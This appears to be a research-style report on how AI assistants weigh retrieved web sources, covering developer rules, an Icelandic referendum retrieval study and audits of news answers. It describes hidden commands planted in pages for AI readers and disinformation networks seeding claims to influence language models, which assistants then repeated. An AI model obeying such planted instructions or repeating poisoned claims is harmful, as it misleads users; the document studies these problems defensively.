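A page can also pass as a reliable source by being accurate about nearly everything. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a page that reverses its position on a share $\varphi$ of the claims keeps $1-2\varphi$ of its expected score. A page that does so on one claim in ten therefore keeps 80%, which may be enough to pass the threshold. Their strongest guarantee covers only pages that are wrong about a substantial share of claims, so it doesn't cover a page whose only false claim is the year the bridge opened.

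## Source rules and source errors in deployed assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave, and parts of these apply to retrieved pages.

### Orders and claims in a document

The developers' rules for handling web pages are much clearer about instructions, such as a hidden command for AI systems to recommend a product, than about factual claims, such as the year a bridge opened.

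Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists three parties whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat any instructions in search results, documents and tool outputs as information rather than as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't simply carry them out, but it should take into account that the email contains them.

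OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives every instruction a level of authority, and the model follows the higher level when two conflict, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Since September 2025, the order has been root rules, system, developer, user and guidelines, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Retrieved text isn't on that list. In the 2024 version, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to assume that attached files and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat instructions inside them as information.

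In October 2025 OpenAI added an exception that lets a model sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program from its setup guide presumably wants the agent to follow the guide. The exception is sensible, but the model now has to judge which documents the user wants it to follow.

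A model could follow all these rules and still accept a false claim from a page. The article misled GPT-5 about the trading penalty just by stating a wrong figure and labeling the correct one a mistake.

Anthropic offers general principles on what Claude should believe. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. Anthropic also wants Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this means contradicting official scientific or government bodies, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason. On political topics, Claude should stay factually accurate and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

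These principles are compatible with the log-odds rule, although Anthropic gives no weights. The advice about unreliable websites assumes that Claude can identify them. More detailed rules may exist elsewhere, because Anthropic says in its announcement of the constitution that it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters such as medical advice and tool integrations.

*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's summary of the February 2025 Spec, includes a principle called "Seek the truth together". In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for search because a question can contain a claim. If a user asks why a bridge opened late, in 1934, an agent may search for reasons for the delay without ever checking the year.

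None of these documents shows how a model behaves in practice. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target for its models' behaviour, and models in controlled tests often failed to act on their own judgements of sources.

### A public service tested before its launch

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed field evidence in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The government funds the service but doesn't control its content. They tested it before its relaunch, ahead of a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining the EU.

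Language models wrote 287 questions that covered the public debate. Google's Gemini models answered each question twice, once using only an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

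| | Web search | Curated archive |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 187 | 262 |
| Reasons for which reviewers could flag a source | Untrustworthy or irrelevant | Outdated |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 35% | 6% |
| Reviews that found the answer addressed the question | 91.5% | 48.5% |
| Of those, reviews that found it factually accurate | 85% | 89% |

The 35% and 6% aren't comparable, because reviewers had no way to flag an archive article as untrustworthy. The 35% also includes any answer with at least one flagged source, and web answers cited nearly six sources on average. Reviewers flagged about 10% of the individual web citations, 87 as untrustworthy and 23 as irrelevant.

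An answer with a flagged source may still be correct. Reviewers objected mostly to the type of source. In their 77 written comments on web pages, the most common complaints were that the outlet was partisan (17), the page was an opinion piece (16), and the answer cited a secondary report when a primary source was available (15).

Whether an opinion piece is a bad source depends on the question. The largest group of questions, 83 of the 287, was about competing positions in the debate. If a user asks what opponents of membership argue, an opponent's column is primary evidence. The complaint about secondary reports comes closest to showing poor weighting, since better evidence existed. But the model may not have retrieved that evidence, and the study doesn't compare the cited pages with everything the searches returned.

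The flags are also individual judgements, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to measure how well they agree. The reviewers could see which outlet each page came from, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that experts on the EU may hold views about membership that affect which sources they trust.

Readers would have had trouble spotting the weak sources from the answers alone. Web answers with flagged sources did about as well as the others at addressing the question, staying in scope and avoiding invented facts. But when reviewers judged each answer as a whole, they considered 47% of the answers with flagged sources publishable after minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest.

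The archive's low score for addressing the question is partly a good sign, because in 87% of the failures the model said that the archive didn't contain enough information. Models in other tests rarely abstained when two sources contradicted each other, but here the archive usually had nothing on the subject, which is probably easier to recognise than a contradiction.

### How little the instructions changed

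The prompt for web search already told the model to prefer reputable and primary sources, and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. It also listed trusted domains. To measure the effect of that list, the researchers had the model answer all the questions again, once with the list and once without it. Listed domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it.

These figures measure how closely the model followed the list, not the quality of its sources, since a page outside the list can still be good. But a developer can't rely on the list to control what the assistant cites.

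The original system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers. But in the new runs from the same experiment, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model, questions and search tool were the same. The main differences were that the new runs collected citations in a structured format and took place a few days apart.

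The search tool could evidently find RÚV, and the model had no fixed tendency to avoid it. The political profile of the sources also changed, from Icelandic news outlets with audiences to the right of the population in the original answers to outlets whose audiences matched the population in the new runs. An audit of one product may therefore be a poor guide to another that uses the same model.

The study also shows a limit of lists that rate whole sites. Vísir, a mainstream news portal, was flagged as untrustworthy several times, always for opinion pieces contributed by members of the public. A trusted-domain list would treat these pieces the same as the newsroom's reporting.

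### Audits of news answers and false news sites

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%.

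Those sourcing problems include missing and incorrect attributions. An assistant that took a correct fact from a good newspaper but credited the wrong outlet would count as a failure, even if it had weighed its sources well. The 31% therefore doesn't measure how often assistants trusted the worse of two sources. The same limitation applies to a 2025 test of eight AI answer engines by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, which Einarsson and colleagues cite. Citations to news sources were wrong in most of those tests, but a wrong citation doesn't show which source the model relied on.

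Audits of false news sites give more direct evidence of whether assistants believe what their sources claim. Einarsson and colleagues describe a 2025 audit by the rating company NewsGuard that examined a network of Kremlin-linked sites. The network publishes millions of articles a year that few people read, apparently to influence language models. Leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of the responses tested.

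That figure shows that planted claims can reach users of commercial products. It isn't an estimate of how often they do, because the auditors asked about claims they already knew the network was spreading. It also doesn't show why the chatbots repeated the claims. An assistant might have found accurate pages as well and weighed them poorly, or it might have found only the false page and had no conflict to weigh.

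Follow-up research by Alyukov and colleagues (2025) favours the second explanation. They attribute such citations mainly to data voids, which are niche questions with little authoritative coverage. A journalist showed a similar effect in 2026 by publishing an invented claim on a personal page, which mainstream assistants repeated as fact within a day. If nobody else had written about the subject, the assistants had no contradictory page to use, but they could still have detected that the claim came from a single personal site.

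The two explanations call for different remedies. Publishing accurate pages fills a data void but doesn't help if the model already retrieves such pages but doesn't use them. Auditors could distinguish the two cases by saving every page the assistant retrieved and checking whether any were accurate.

Data voids are probably more common in small languages. About 370,000 people speak Icelandic, and Einarsson and colleagues point out that trustworthy Icelandic material was scarce or absent for many of their referendum questions.

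### Deferring to institutions

An instruction to distrust unreliable sources requires someone to decide which sources are unreliable. Schuster and colleagues found that models have source preferences of their own, so leaving the decision to the model still favors some sources over others.

Developers can have an assistant generally follow official bodies, established newspapers and scientific organisations. These often have records to draw on and procedures for correcting mistakes. A model can't visit the archive behind a bridge register, for example, so the register's past accuracy may be the best evidence it has. Publishing a ranking of sources also lets outsiders predict and criticise the assistant's behaviour. Forgers can invent a convincing study in minutes, but they can't easily publish it on a government website.

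The main worry is that institutions can have their own interests or come to serve someone else's. Iceland's government proposed the referendum and was the first since 2013 that didn't oppose joining the EU. An assistant that always ranked government sources first would have tended to favour one participant in the debate.

Defenders of deference can reply that this is a reason to weigh institutions differently on some topics, not to ignore them. Suppose a ministry is right 95% of the time on routine facts but 60% of the time when its own policy is at stake. If a question has two possible answers, the ministry's report should multiply the odds of the answer it gives by 19 in the first case and by only 1.5 in the second. The assistant could still rely on the ministry for the date of the vote but look elsewhere for the likely effect on fishing.

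This reply works when the conflict of interest is visible. When it isn't, somebody has to judge which institutions are captured, and people on opposite sides of a dispute will often disagree about that too. Einarsson and colleagues have a related worry about approved lists, which can improve reliability but give editorial power to whoever maintains them, an uncomfortable role for a public body.

### Judging the evidence on its merits

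An assistant could instead judge each source by the evidence it gives for its claim. This is closest to Anthropic's principle that confidence should follow the evidence, even against official positions. A correct minority view can then prevail, as when a lone researcher has good data and an institution is repeating an old mistake.

Most challenges to a well-supported position are wrong, and models are easily swayed by claims that only look like evidence, such as the impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's test.

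Suppose 100 pages contradict an official finding and five of them are right. A model that accepts 90% of the correct pages and 20% of the incorrect ones will accept 4.5 correct pages and 19 incorrect ones on average, so only about 19% of the pages it accepts will be right. The harm could also spread widely, because the same model may make the same mistake for everyone who asks. Anthropic similarly says Claude should be careful about promoting its own views because it talks to a very large number of people at once.

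Much depends on how well the model can check challenges to the official view. If it accepted only 1% of the incorrect pages, about 83% of the challenges it accepted would be right. It might get closer to that by departing from the official view only when it can verify primary evidence, such as a court ruling or a dataset it can recalculate. A good challenge can also lower its confidence in the official answer, say from 95% to 80%, without replacing that answer.

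The case for independent judgement should therefore get stronger as models improve, at least on questions where they can check the evidence. There may be little to check for an anonymous official's statement or a death toll in a war zone, and then models have to rely mostly on the source's record.

### Showing the disagreement

A third position is that the assistant should report who claims what on disputed matters and let the user decide. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, says a neutral writer attributes every controversial claim to a source and describes the debate without joining it, so that each side agrees its view has been fairly represented. This approach respects the user's judgement and spares an AI company from acting as an editor for millions of people.

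A rule to show every view leads to false balance if an assistant follows it literally. If a register and an anonymous post disagree about a year and the assistant gives them equal space, the user may conclude that the year is in serious doubt. Users aren't well placed to correct this impression, because people were never reliable judges of online sources, even when they had a list of links to inspect, as Einarsson and colleagues note. The assistant also can't show every view, so it has to rank sources anyway when it decides which to leave out.

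An assistant can show a disagreement without treating the sides as equal. Sanger would include the proportion of people on each side where this is available. On factual questions that can mislead, since many people may have taken their view from one mistaken report. It would be more useful to state each side's evidence, so that readers can see which answer is better supported and why. For example, an assistant could write, "The national register gives 1932. Two blogs give 1934, but neither names a source."

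Anthropic also limits neutrality by treating deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. So Claude can describe an ongoing dispute among researchers but shouldn't present a settled question as open.

It's also unclear how much of the choice would pass to the user. Claude treats controversial topics in a balanced way by default, but businesses that build on it can turn this off, for instance to help people practise debating. OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024) similarly gave developers and users the final say over many defaults.

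Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting users choose, before they ask a question, which sites or types of source the assistant may search. Few mainstream assistants offer this, and the researchers haven't tested how it would affect users' trust or how often they check a claim. This setting would let a user exclude opinion columns without imposing that rule on everyone, but it would also let someone limit a search to two outlets that copy each other, so no disagreement would appear.
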